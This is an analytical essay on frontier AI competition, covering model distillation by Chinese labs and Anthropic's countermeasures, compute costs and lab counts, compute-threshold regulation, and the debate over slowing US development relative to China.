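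The American government goes further than Anthropic. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which the NSA, CISA and FBI published in September, called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". Anthropic says it identified the labs with high confidence, but outsiders cannot check its counts. It also has an interest in the matter because it competes with these labs and campaigns for export controls. It argues that people wrongly take the labs' rapid progress as proof that the controls do not work.

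### How much could the data have helped?

Lambert judged in February that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. He estimated that Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges came to a combined 150 to 400 billion tokens, at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, and thought this was enough to improve post-training meaningfully. Olmo 3's comparable training set had 20 billion tokens. OpenThoughts 3, the largest public set listed in RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*, has about 10 billion.

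Lambert still doubted that distillation was crucial to these labs, because fitting another model's outputs into a training recipe is a research problem and training on them sometimes makes the new model worse. In a later post, he adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. He considers distillation most useful for getting started in a new field, such as the research-level physics problems where American labs are far ahead. After that, a lab still has to generate and filter more data and do extensive reinforcement learning, which now contributes more of the final performance than it used to.

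The September counts are much higher than those Lambert had in February. DeepSeek's count is about 80 times as high, so his verdict of "negligible" may not hold for its later models. But the number of exchanges does not predict which lab does best. Alibaba had 44 times as many exchanges as Z.AI, yet Z.AI ranked above it on the Artificial Analysis index in early September. The comparison is crude because some exchanges served the labs' own customers or helped their engineers, and the counts cover only what Anthropic detected on its own models.

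Alibaba's place on the list also weakens one explanation for which labs distil. After the February report, the blog Interconnected argued that the three accused labs were all independent companies struggling to get good data. Alibaba, which Anthropic says ran the biggest campaign, is one of China's largest internet companies.

### Tighter defences in the autumn

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* reported that new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. The company focused on protecting Claude's written reasoning, because another model can learn more from it than from a final answer. Anthropic now restricts how developers can change a conversation around that reasoning. According to its *Preserved thinking*, the restriction covers all developer accounts for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but only new accounts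 for some other models.

These defences cost Anthropic and some of its customers money. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that Anthropic gave up several trillion tokens of paid traffic, and that since 24 September it has charged for some requests its filters block, including some from legitimate customers. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic puts the rate of false alarms below 0.1%. All of these results come from the company's own evaluations, and it doesn't know how long the defences will keep working.

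Even a 99% cut in the exchanges a large lab can collect from a rival's model might leave it with enough training data. One per cent of the exchanges counted for Alibaba is 1.5 million, nearly twice the number of examples DeepSeek used to train smaller models on R1's outputs. Labs can also train on the outputs of open-weight models, which no company can block, though these models are weaker than the best closed ones.

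The early signs that the defences are having an effect are second-hand. One of Reuters' sources partly blamed them for the delay to Z.AI's GLM-5.5, and The Information reported that DeepSeek was having trouble with rivals' hidden reasoning, according to Tom's Hardware. If distillation had made followers' compute three times as effective and the defences removed all of that benefit, then in the simple model their lag would grow by about five months. The increase would take time to appear, because labs can keep training on data they have already collected.

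### Borrowing the leader's compute

A lab that distils a rival's model relies mainly on the compute used to train that model, known as the teacher. If the teacher uses 100 billion parameters for each token, at two operations per parameter, generating 400 billion tokens (the top of Lambert's range) takes about 8 × 10²² FLOP. Epoch's speculative estimate for training GPT-5 is about 800 times as much, and it excludes the experiments beforehand. The follower gets some of the benefit of the teacher's training compute, but only after another lab has paid for it.

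A lab that trains on a rival's outputs also has to wait until it can use the rival's model. All seven campaigns in Anthropic's September report targeted generally available models, not Claude Mythos, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. Lambert thinks Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, probably came too late to help train Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2. Leading labs can meanwhile use their unreleased models to help train their next ones.

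Some Chinese AI leaders see the same limit. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. The Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased him as saying that copying Claude could at best help ByteDance keep closing the gap, and was unlikely to help it overtake Claude. The Information reported instead that the ban was meant to avoid trouble with the White House.

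A student model can still outperform the teacher model it was distilled from. Lambert recalls that Claude Sonnet once outperformed the larger Claude Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus. A trailing lab could likewise combine several teachers' outputs with strong reinforcement learning of its own and briefly take the lead, especially if the leader's next model were late. To pull further ahead, the lab would need improvements it couldn't learn from any teacher's outputs, and finding them would require its own experiments and chips.

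## How many developers can afford to compete at the frontier?

Probably only about five developers can afford to compete at the frontier, and only three of them, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, have led the ECI since GPT-4's release in March 2023. Matching the leaders' equipment becomes two to three times as expensive each year. Far more developers can afford a model that would have led a year or two earlier, and these models account for most of the forecast growth in the number of large models.

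### Counting the labs

A lab can count as within three months of the frontier if its best released model scores at least as high on the ECI as the world's best model did three months earlier. The table applies this rule, and a six-month version of it, to Epoch AI's scores from June 2026.

| Date | Score needed for three months | Labs that had it | Score needed for six months | Labs that had it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
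| 1 June 2024 | 125.8 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic | 125.8 | the same three |
| 1 June 2025 | 142.7 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic | 136.6 | these three, DeepSeek, xAI, Alibaba |
| 1 June 2026 | 155.9 | OpenAI, Anthropic | 153.4 | these two, Google DeepMind, Meta |

The drop from six labs to four means little. Epoch dates OpenAI's o1, which raised the leading score by six points, to 17 December 2024, so a count on 17 June 2025 would have included only three labs within six months of the frontier. A count on 17 June 2026 would also have included three, because Meta's Muse Spark would have fallen 0.2 points short. Alibaba missed the 1 June 2026 count by about the same amount. The scores are far too imprecise for such small differences to matter.

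The Artificial Analysis index suggests that a similar group was at the frontier in November 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all passed October's best score by then, and Meta's October model was two points below that score. The best Chinese model was 18 points behind the leader.

On other tests, more developers are near the top. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found four companies within 25 points of one another on Arena in March 2026: Anthropic (1,503), xAI (1,495), Google (1,494) and OpenAI (1,481). DeepSeek had 1,424. Arena's ratings work like chess ratings, so these figures imply that voters would prefer Anthropic's model to OpenAI's about 53% of the time and to DeepSeek's about 61% of the time. The gaps may be small because many of the voters' questions don't need the best model.

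On the version of the Artificial Analysis index used in July 2026, Moonshot would also have counted as within three months of the frontier. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* gives Moonshot's Kimi K3 a score of 57, one point more than Claude Opus 4.8, which was then about two months old. Version 5 of the index, which has harder tests, later put Moonshot much further behind.

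The lead changes hands often, but among very few labs. The Decoder counted 17 changes from February 2024 to June 2026, including cases where a lab overtook its own model, as OpenAI did when o1 replaced o1-mini. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, counts 12 changes from one lab to another between March 2023 and November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol led in July, and Claude Fable 5.2 set a record score of 174 in November. These frequent changes suggest that the leaders compete closely, but they do not show that a newcomer could join them.

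### What a frontier training system costs

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, estimated the cost of the leaders' training systems in *Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026* (2025).

| Year | Training system | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | $5–7 billion |
| 2025 | 100,000 chips in Nvidia's GB200 racks | $7–11 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000 chips in such racks, using about 1 gigawatt | $35–45 billion |

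The midpoints rise from $6 billion to $40 billion in two years, or about 2.6-fold a year. In June 2025 Nesov wrote that only Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had frontier training compute and were also trying to build artificial general intelligence. He was confident that Google and OpenAI would still have frontier training compute in 2026, but unsure whether the other three had started building new sites in time or could raise the money. A new site takes at least nine months to build and another two or three to fill with chips.

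Nesov's list of five was still right in September 2026, when Epoch AI named the same companies as the largest frontier developers by compute. Anthropic, Meta and xAI also did better than he had feared. xAI's Memphis campus had passed one gigawatt, Meta was training at its gigawatt-scale Prometheus site, and forecasters expected Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year. But these figures are for total capacity, which also serves customers, so they do not prove that each company had a single training system of the size Nesov described.

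A lab can rent this equipment instead of buying it, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do. This spreads out the cost, but the bills are still enormous. Google's contract for 110,000 of SpaceX's chips comes to about $11 billion a year, the top of Nesov's range for the cost of building a system with roughly that many chips in 2025.

A single training run can be much cheaper. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is about 46 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation, or $92 million at $2 an hour. But a newcomer with $92 million could not have built GPT-5, because it would also have needed the research that came before the run. OpenAI expected to spend about $9 billion on research compute in 2025. That figure is probably a better guide to the cost of competing than the price of one run or one data centre.

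### How long can two labs outgrow the industry?

OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to grow so fast partly because most of the world's AI chips were doing something else. Epoch AI estimates that the two labs used 15–20% of the chips in operation at the end of 2025. In an illustration, it starts from 20% and supposes that their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

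$$\text{share after } t \text{ years} = 20\% \times \left(\frac{4}{3}\right)^{t}$$

At this pace, the two labs' share of the world's AI chips would double from 20% to 40% in 2.4 years (Epoch rounds this to two and a half) and reach 84% in five years (Epoch gives about 80%). They would have every AI chip in the world after 5.6 years, so they cannot keep up this pace for much longer than five years. If they started from 15%, they would have 63% after five years.

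A leading lab has less room to grow if the others grow just as fast. By Epoch's median estimates, the five best-equipped labs had 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 38% of the about 16 million in operation worldwide. At the same relative pace, they would have about 78% by the middle of 2028. The world total is uncertain because it depends on how quickly new chips start working. If that takes six months instead of three, the total for the end of 2025 falls to about 12 million, and the five labs already had half of it.

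The leaders could slow down before they run out of chips to take over. Long contracts tie up much of the remaining capacity, so a lab may have to buy out another user, as Anthropic did at Colossus 1. OpenAI's plans also imply somewhat slower growth. It forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027. If that means 12, its capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold in 2024 and 2025.

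Once the leaders use most of the world's AI chips, their compute can grow only about as fast as total supply. Epoch calculates that the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year to keep quadrupling that compute, even with better chips. That spending could be $1 trillion in 2027, or almost 1% of world output. Three more doublings would take it to $8 trillion, which Epoch thinks is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

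Even if the two labs did reach 84%, total compute would have grown 243-fold in five years, so the remaining 16% would be nearly 50 times what all other developers have today. But it would be less than a fifth of the two leaders' combined compute. Other developers could then train models that would impress today's users and still be far short of compute by the standards of the time.

### More large models, but few of the largest

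Whether the number of "frontier-scale" models seems to be rising or flat depends on how they are counted. The number trained with more than a fixed amount of compute multiplies, because the industry's largest training runs grow about fourfold a year and smaller developers follow. The number trained with close to as much compute as the largest run changes much less.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute. At the time, about 30 publicly available models had used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and two had used more than 10²⁶. Epoch AI made a similar forecast a month later, with a median scenario and two extreme ones.

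| Forecast | Models above a fixed amount of compute | Models within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 103–306 above 10²⁵ FLOP and 45–148 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028 | 14–16 a year from 2025 to 2028 (90% interval: 6–35) |
| Epoch AI | 235 above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 (extreme scenarios: 61 and 528) | 11 in 2030 (extreme scenarios: 3 and 56) |

Kumar and Manning project the growth of total AI compute, assign 30–40% of it to training released models, and divide that share among models of different sizes as developers did from 2017 to 2023. In those years, models in each size group used about ten times as much compute as those in the group below, both in total and per model, so each group contained roughly the same number of models. When the largest training run grows tenfold, another group passes any fixed compute threshold, but the number of models in the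 top group stays about the same.

Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, for example, belongs in only one of these counts. Epoch AI speculatively estimates its training compute at 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above 10²⁵ but only about a thirtieth of the estimate for Grok 4.

Neither forecast gives a number of labs. Five labs could produce the 14 to 16 large models that Kumar and Manning expect if each released three a year. Kumar and Manning also assume that more developers will train at the largest scale, and they cite xAI, Inflection and Mistral as recent arrivals. Of these, only xAI was among the five labs with the most compute by September 2026, so they may have overestimated how many developers would train at that scale.

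### Could more labs afford it?

Cheaper chips mainly help labs match past frontier models. Chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI, so the cost of a training run that uses a fixed amount of computing power halves in a little over two and a half years. But if the computing power used in the largest runs keeps growing 4.2-fold a year, the cost of matching them more than triples each year.

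A new lab can start by renting chips instead of building data centres, but it has to bid against OpenAI and Anthropic for them. It may also need chips connected in large groups. Nesov points out that a large reasoning model runs much more slowly if it does not fit within one or a few groups of tightly connected chips. H100s come in groups of eight, and GB200 racks connect 72. Since reinforcement learning requires a model to generate a lot of text, a lab cannot fully make up for small groups by renting more of them.

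A large state could also afford a $40 billion training system, and a government supercomputer has already helped the Allen Institute for AI make training data for Olmo 3. But one purchase would not keep a state at the frontier for long. If the leaders' costs keep rising 2.6-fold a year, a state that matched their system in 2026 would have to spend almost seven times as much to match them again in 2028.

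Building on an open-weight model is the cheapest way to compete near the frontier. In early 2026, these models were only about four months behind the best closed ones, and a company can build a good product on one without paying for pre-training. It can even add capabilities cheaply, as DeepSeek did when it turned V3 into R1. But the company depends on another developer to keep paying for large training runs and releasing the models for free.

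Revenue helps the leading labs stay ahead because they can spend it on more chips. China's six leading AI companies together earn only about 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined AI revenue, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. A new lab with a brilliant idea would also struggle to catch up. Nesov argues that it would need at least a year to build a frontier training system, and in that time the idea could leak or rivals could discover it themselves.

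The case that only a handful of labs will last is stronger for the frontier itself, but higher costs do not automatically reduce their number. Nesov's estimates rose almost sevenfold between 2024 and 2026, and two or three labs were within three months of the frontier throughout. In Epoch AI's scenarios, the number of models near the largest run is lowest when investment stalls and highest when it booms. These are assumptions rather than findings, but they are reasonable because the investors who pay for $100 billion data centres may also be willing to back several competitors.

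### Mistral

The French lab Mistral once trained at nearly the same scale as the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that its 2024 model Mistral Large 2 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, as much as GPT-4 and more than half of Kumar and Manning's figure for GPT-4o. The November 2024 version has an ECI of 128.7, a score Claude 3.5 Sonnet had passed five months earlier. Mistral Medium 3, from May 2025, has an ECI of 135.3, which OpenAI's o1-preview had passed nearly eight months earlier. By February 2026 Mistral was almost 18 months behind on the ECI.

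In September 2025, Mistral announced a funding round of €1.7 billion, led by the chip-equipment maker ASML. That was about $2 billion, a large sum for a start-up but less than a third of Nesov's lowest estimate for the cost of a frontier training system that year. Grok 4, released two months earlier, probably used more than 20 times as much training compute as Mistral Large 2.

Mistral's lag grew as the largest training runs moved out of its reach, as one would expect if compute matters. But its methods were also weaker than DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's V3 came out a month after the November version of Mistral's Large 2, used about a sixth of the training compute, and scores more than four points higher. More chips alone would probably not have made Mistral a leader. Better methods might not have been enough either, since DeepSeek was more than six months behind the frontier by June 2026.

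## What does this imply for overseeing AI developers?

Governments can find the developers most likely to build dangerous new models, because those developers need huge numbers of chips. But watching only the largest developers helps only for a limited time, since open-weight labs may reach the same capabilities four to nine months later. The same gap limits how much American labs can slow down if Chinese labs do not, although people disagree about how strict that limit is.

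### Why regulators look at chips

A 2024 paper by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argues for overseeing AI through compute. Outsiders can detect a large stock of chips because it fills a data centre and draws a lot of power. Regulators can count the chips, sellers can withhold them, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. Algorithms and data are harder to track and restrict because they are easy to copy. A government could therefore use compute to learn who is building large models, influence which developers get chips, and enforce its rules. The paper also warns that badly designed controls could harm privacy and concentrate power.

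Outsiders can estimate who has the chips. Epoch AI estimated how many chips five American labs had from power figures, cloud bills and company statements. Finding out how a company uses its chips is much harder. More than half of Colossus's capacity stood idle in 2025, and nobody outside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google knows how much compute they used to train their 2026 models. A regulator would need the developers' own records to see how they use their chips.

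Smaller training runs are also easy to miss. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, about one for every 7,800 H100-equivalents operating worldwide a year later.

### Which developers the laws reach

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing a systemic risk.

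California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a higher threshold, 10²⁶ FLOP. California counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for catastrophic risks, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois also has a $500 million revenue test.

| Test | Developers that meet it, by outside estimates |
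|---|---|
| More than 10²⁵ FLOP (EU) | the five leading American labs, Mistral, Alibaba |
| More than 10²⁶ FLOP (California, New York) | xAI, probably OpenAI, and possibly others that do not publish their training compute |
| More than $500 million in revenue (Illinois, and California's heaviest duties) | OpenAI, Anthropic, and the labs owned by Google, Meta and SpaceX |

A developer can meet a test and still fall outside the law. Kumar and Manning point out that neither the EU nor the United States would regulate a model that its developer trained and offered only in another jurisdiction, such as China.

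The compute tests sometimes cover the weaker of two models but not the stronger. Mistral Large 2 is above the EU's threshold, at about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek's R1 is below it, at about 4 × 10²⁴, yet scores 11 ECI points higher. GPT-4.5 is probably above the American threshold and GPT-5 probably below it, although GPT-5 scores nearly 13 points higher.

Pre-training DeepSeek's V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is about 3% below the EU's threshold. If DeepSeek did as much reinforcement learning for V4-Pro, relative to pre-training, as it did for V3.2, the model is over the threshold.

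### What a count of operations misses

Epoch AI and members of Google DeepMind's policy newsletter list three weaknesses of current compute rules. (Google has an interest here, since the rules apply to its models.)

Some computing operations improve a model much more than others. OpenAI's o1, at its high setting, scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, while GPT-4o scored 48%. On MATH Level 5, o1 scored 95% and GPT-4o 50%. Epoch guesses that the reasoning training that separates them took less than 10% extra compute, although o1 also uses more compute on each answer. The same amount of extra pre-training would have changed the scores very little.

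This weakness matters more as labs move compute away from pre-training. SemiAnalysis, quoted by Qian, estimates that post-training used about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and projects that it will use 55% in late 2026, while pre-training's share falls from 67% to 7%. A law can count both kinds of compute, but simply adding them treats every operation as equally useful.

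Developers also use compute that the rules may not count. When a lab distils a small model from a large one, most rules count only the small model's training. Most also leave out the training of reward models, which grade another model's answers. Producing synthetic text for Microsoft's Phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as its pre-training. The EU counts compute used to produce synthetic text, but the 2023 US executive order, which is no longer in force, did not.

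A model can become more capable after training. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, gives a model access to files, programs and other tools, which makes it much better at programming without extra training compute.

Sara Hooker's broader objection, in a 2024 essay on compute thresholds, was that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed number is likely to miss dangerous models. She preferred thresholds that adjust as models change, combined with other measures of risk. The comparison of R1 with Mistral Large 2 supports her point about the relationship between compute and risk.

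### A first filter, a moving threshold or a rule for companies

Epoch AI replies that a threshold only has to identify the models that deserve closer examination. Compute suits this purpose because developers decide roughly how much to use before training starts, auditors can check the amount afterwards, and the figure means the same thing at every company. Regulators can then test the selected models directly. This is a good defence of using thresholds to find new capabilities at the frontier, but it is weaker for followers such as DeepSeek, because regulators may never examine a model that falls below the threshold.

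Fixed thresholds will also catch more models every year. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10²⁶. A threshold at a tenth of the largest training run would keep the number caught each year roughly steady.

But a threshold that rises with the frontier eventually leaves out models as dangerous as those it once covered. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in the largest training run, at 10²⁶ FLOP, and the threshold is always a tenth of the largest run. At the growth rates used earlier to estimate the lag of a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute, developers could train a model with that capability below the threshold after about 11 months. If the threshold stayed at 10²⁵ FLOP, this would take 25 months, because only better methods would bring the capability below it. The fixed threshold covers a known danger for longer,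 but regulators would have to look at many more harmless models.

A rule aimed at companies avoids some of these problems because it can cover everything a lab does with its chips, including experiments and unreleased models. But revenue is a poor way to choose the companies. Anthropic earned only $41 million in 2023, so a $500 million revenue threshold would have missed it just before Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4. Safe Superintelligence has raised at least $7 billion but has no product and probably almost no revenue. A threshold based on a company's total stock of chips would work better for start-ups like these.

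### Better efficiency helps large and small developers

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why large developers tend to reach new capabilities first even as training gets cheaper. They measure efficiency per dollar, so it includes cheaper chips as well as better algorithms:

$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

Here *i* is the money a developer spends on training compute, *f_h* converts that money into operations, and *f_a* converts the operations into performance, *p*. Both functions improve over time. As a result, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it (the access effect). A given budget also buys better performance, which helps the developers with the largest budgets too (the performance effect).

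Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient each year and chips 1.3 times as cost-effective. A model that costs $100 million today would cost about $26 million in a year and less than $7 million in two. But a lab that still spends $100 million next year would get a model that would cost $390 million today.

New dangerous capabilities should therefore appear first at the largest developers and then spread. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing these developers can address the most severe risks "at least for a time".

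In the basic model, budgets stay constant, everyone gets new methods at once, and developers can use only AI models they trained themselves. In practice, the leaders increase their budgets faster and keep some methods secret, which widens their advantage. Open weights and theft narrow it by giving others a capable AI model without the cost of training it. Smaller developers can also catch up where extra performance stops being useful, as happened long ago with programs that read handwritten digits.

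The expectation that large developers come first also fails for some specialised models. Pilz and colleagues note that DeepMind's AlphaFold took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train. Similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon, and that much training compute is 100,000 times below the EU's threshold.

### From the frontier to open weights

The access effect can be very large for modest capabilities. Mertens and colleagues tracked the smallest models that scored at least 15% on MMLU-Pro. Among major developers, the training compute needed fell 50-fold in about two years, from 10^23.1 FLOP for a Google model to 10^21.4 for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. With smaller developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold.

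If a dangerous capability first needed 10²⁶ FLOP, a 50-fold fall in the compute required would bring the requirement down to 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of the EU's threshold. An 8,000-fold fall would bring it down to about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which one H100 at 40% utilisation could perform in a year.

Falls this large are unlikely for the hardest capabilities, since a score of 15% is easy to reach by current standards. The 50-fold figure also seems to leave out a lot of compute. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a much larger model it had already trained, and 10^21.4 FLOP appears to cover only the retraining. So the figure is better evidence of what a developer can do with an existing model than of what it takes to train one from scratch.

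Open weights probably spread a capability faster than cheaper training does. Suppose a leading lab finishes a dangerous model in January and releases it in March, without its weights. With a lag of four to nine months, the timeline would be:

| Time | Event | Who could still limit its use |
|---|---|---|
| January | The leading lab finishes the model | The lab and its government |
| March | The lab releases it to customers | The lab, by blocking requests or closing accounts |
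| July to December | Another lab releases open weights with the same capability | Almost nobody, once people have copies |
| About two years later | Training a similar model could take a fiftieth of the compute | Almost nobody |

A government that learned about the model in January would have six to 11 months to prepare. If it learned only from the release, it would have four to nine months. It could use that time to fix vulnerable software, ideally with the new model's help. Pilz and colleagues warn that this kind of defence may not work in biology, where even a better model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker one helped create.

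Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, for example, showed a large jump in cyber skills when it appeared in April 2026. A lag of four to nine months would put an open-weight equivalent between August 2026 and January 2027. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* also predicted that China would match Mythos within months. But rivals seem to have had little chance to distil Mythos, which could make the lag longer than usual.

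The last stage also depends on Chinese labs continuing to release their weights. In July ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* discussed whether Beijing had any way to catch a model like Mythos before a lab published it. Kendra Schaefer, a researcher at the consultancy Trivium, thinks a major security incident could change Beijing's mind about open weights, according to Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*.

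### Agreements among a few companies

With so few labs at the frontier, a voluntary agreement can cover nearly all of them. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has no legal force. NDTV Profit named the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, which own the five labs with the most compute, and Nvidia, their main chip supplier. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee.

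The accord therefore covers the labs most likely to develop new capabilities first. But it includes none of the Chinese labs that publish open weights, so even if every signatory keeps its promises, it covers a new capability only until one of those labs catches up.

Keeping the promises may also slow a lab down. In November Anthropic said it would delay work on a new model by at least six weeks, according to Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*. Dario Amodei called this a long time, because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Smaller-scale work will continue and make up some of the lost time. A lab that waits alone could lose its lead, so each lab has a reason to wait only if the others do.

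Anthropic's proposal, set out in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), is that each lab give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that others can verify its promises. Amodei also wants labs in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, but says that some of this is legally difficult and needs government support. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for legislation that would include risk assessments, audits and limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves.

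In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that the evaluators have had less access than Amodei promised, partly because labs want to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that risk reports will have much effect, since a company could write one that meets the rules but reveals little. Both objections apply to the accord, which has no penalties to back up its auditors.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing it down. An agreement to slow down could protect the leading labs from challengers, which is a good reason for governments to write the rules.

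### How far can American labs slow down?

Amodei argues that American labs can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. If the lead is *L* months and American labs advance at a fraction *s* of the Chinese labs' pace, the lead after *t* months is

$$L_t = L - (1 - s)\,t$$

80,000 Hours estimates that Chinese models are about six and a half months behind American ones. If American developers slowed to half the Chinese pace, their lead would be gone after 13 months, and their models would be six and a half months behind where they would otherwise have been. Stopping completely for six weeks would shorten the lead by about 1.4 months.

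Amodei hopes that slowing down could provide "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. That is about two to four times American labs' current lead over China, so by his own argument they cannot gain that much time without a longer lead or an agreement with China.

A slowdown also gives labs more time before a dangerous capability first appears. But once it does, a shorter lead over open-weight labs leaves defenders less time before one of those labs has it too.

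Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei wants to lengthen the US lead over China in AI. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington to stop sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to act against smuggling and remote access. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* (The Indian Express) reports that he also wants better protection against model theft and distillation. Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient for frontier models, but it also benefits when its Chinese competitors have less compute.

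By the earlier estimates, doubling the compute gap would add only about three months to the American lead, and ending distillation would add perhaps five. Added to the current lead, these gains would total between 14 and 15 months, just enough to reach the low end of what Amodei hopes for. The United States would have to widen the compute gap almost 13-fold to gain an extra year from chips alone. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States already has roughly 16 times China's compute, and The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that Chinese executives gave a range of 10 to 100 times.

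Those measures could also make an agreement with China harder to reach. Trivium China reported that Beijing rejected Amodei's first essay and that the state newspaper China Daily called his proposal a "self-serving bid for profit". Schaefer believes that China takes AI risks seriously but does not accept that its own progress is the problem.

In December 2026, Qian replied that when she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer, and that their policies implied a larger lead was always better. She thinks this could become a permanent argument against slowing down.

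Qian also argues that China's supposed advantages would not let it pull ahead during a slowdown. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese text makes up only about 1.1% of the web, so Chinese and American labs mostly pre-train on the same material.

Qian makes a good case that Chinese labs would not suddenly speed up. But they could still catch up if American labs slowed enough, and she does not say how large a lead would be safe.

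The formula above is probably too pessimistic because it assumes that Chinese labs keep their pace whatever American labs do. Chinese labs rely partly on the leaders' methods and models, so they would probably slow down if American labs did. Thezvi believes the US lead is larger than Amodei allows, especially if the worry is that China would push the frontier much further itself.

American officials and advisers have mostly treated the lead as too small to risk. Trump opposes slowing down because he does not want to lose it, according to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026). David Sacks, his former AI adviser, said the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts", 80,000 Hours reported. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called the gap "narrow and fragile" in The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). The article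 also reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 fell from third on the Artificial Analysis index in July to ninth in September, which shows how quickly a follower can lose ground when the leaders keep releasing models.

Other writers doubt that a single number of months can settle the matter. In Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?*, Graham Webster of Stanford points out that people who need to run a capable model on their own computers can use Chinese models but not closed American ones. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military dominance when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. If a lead of a few months would not decide a conflict, American labs could use more of that time for safety work.
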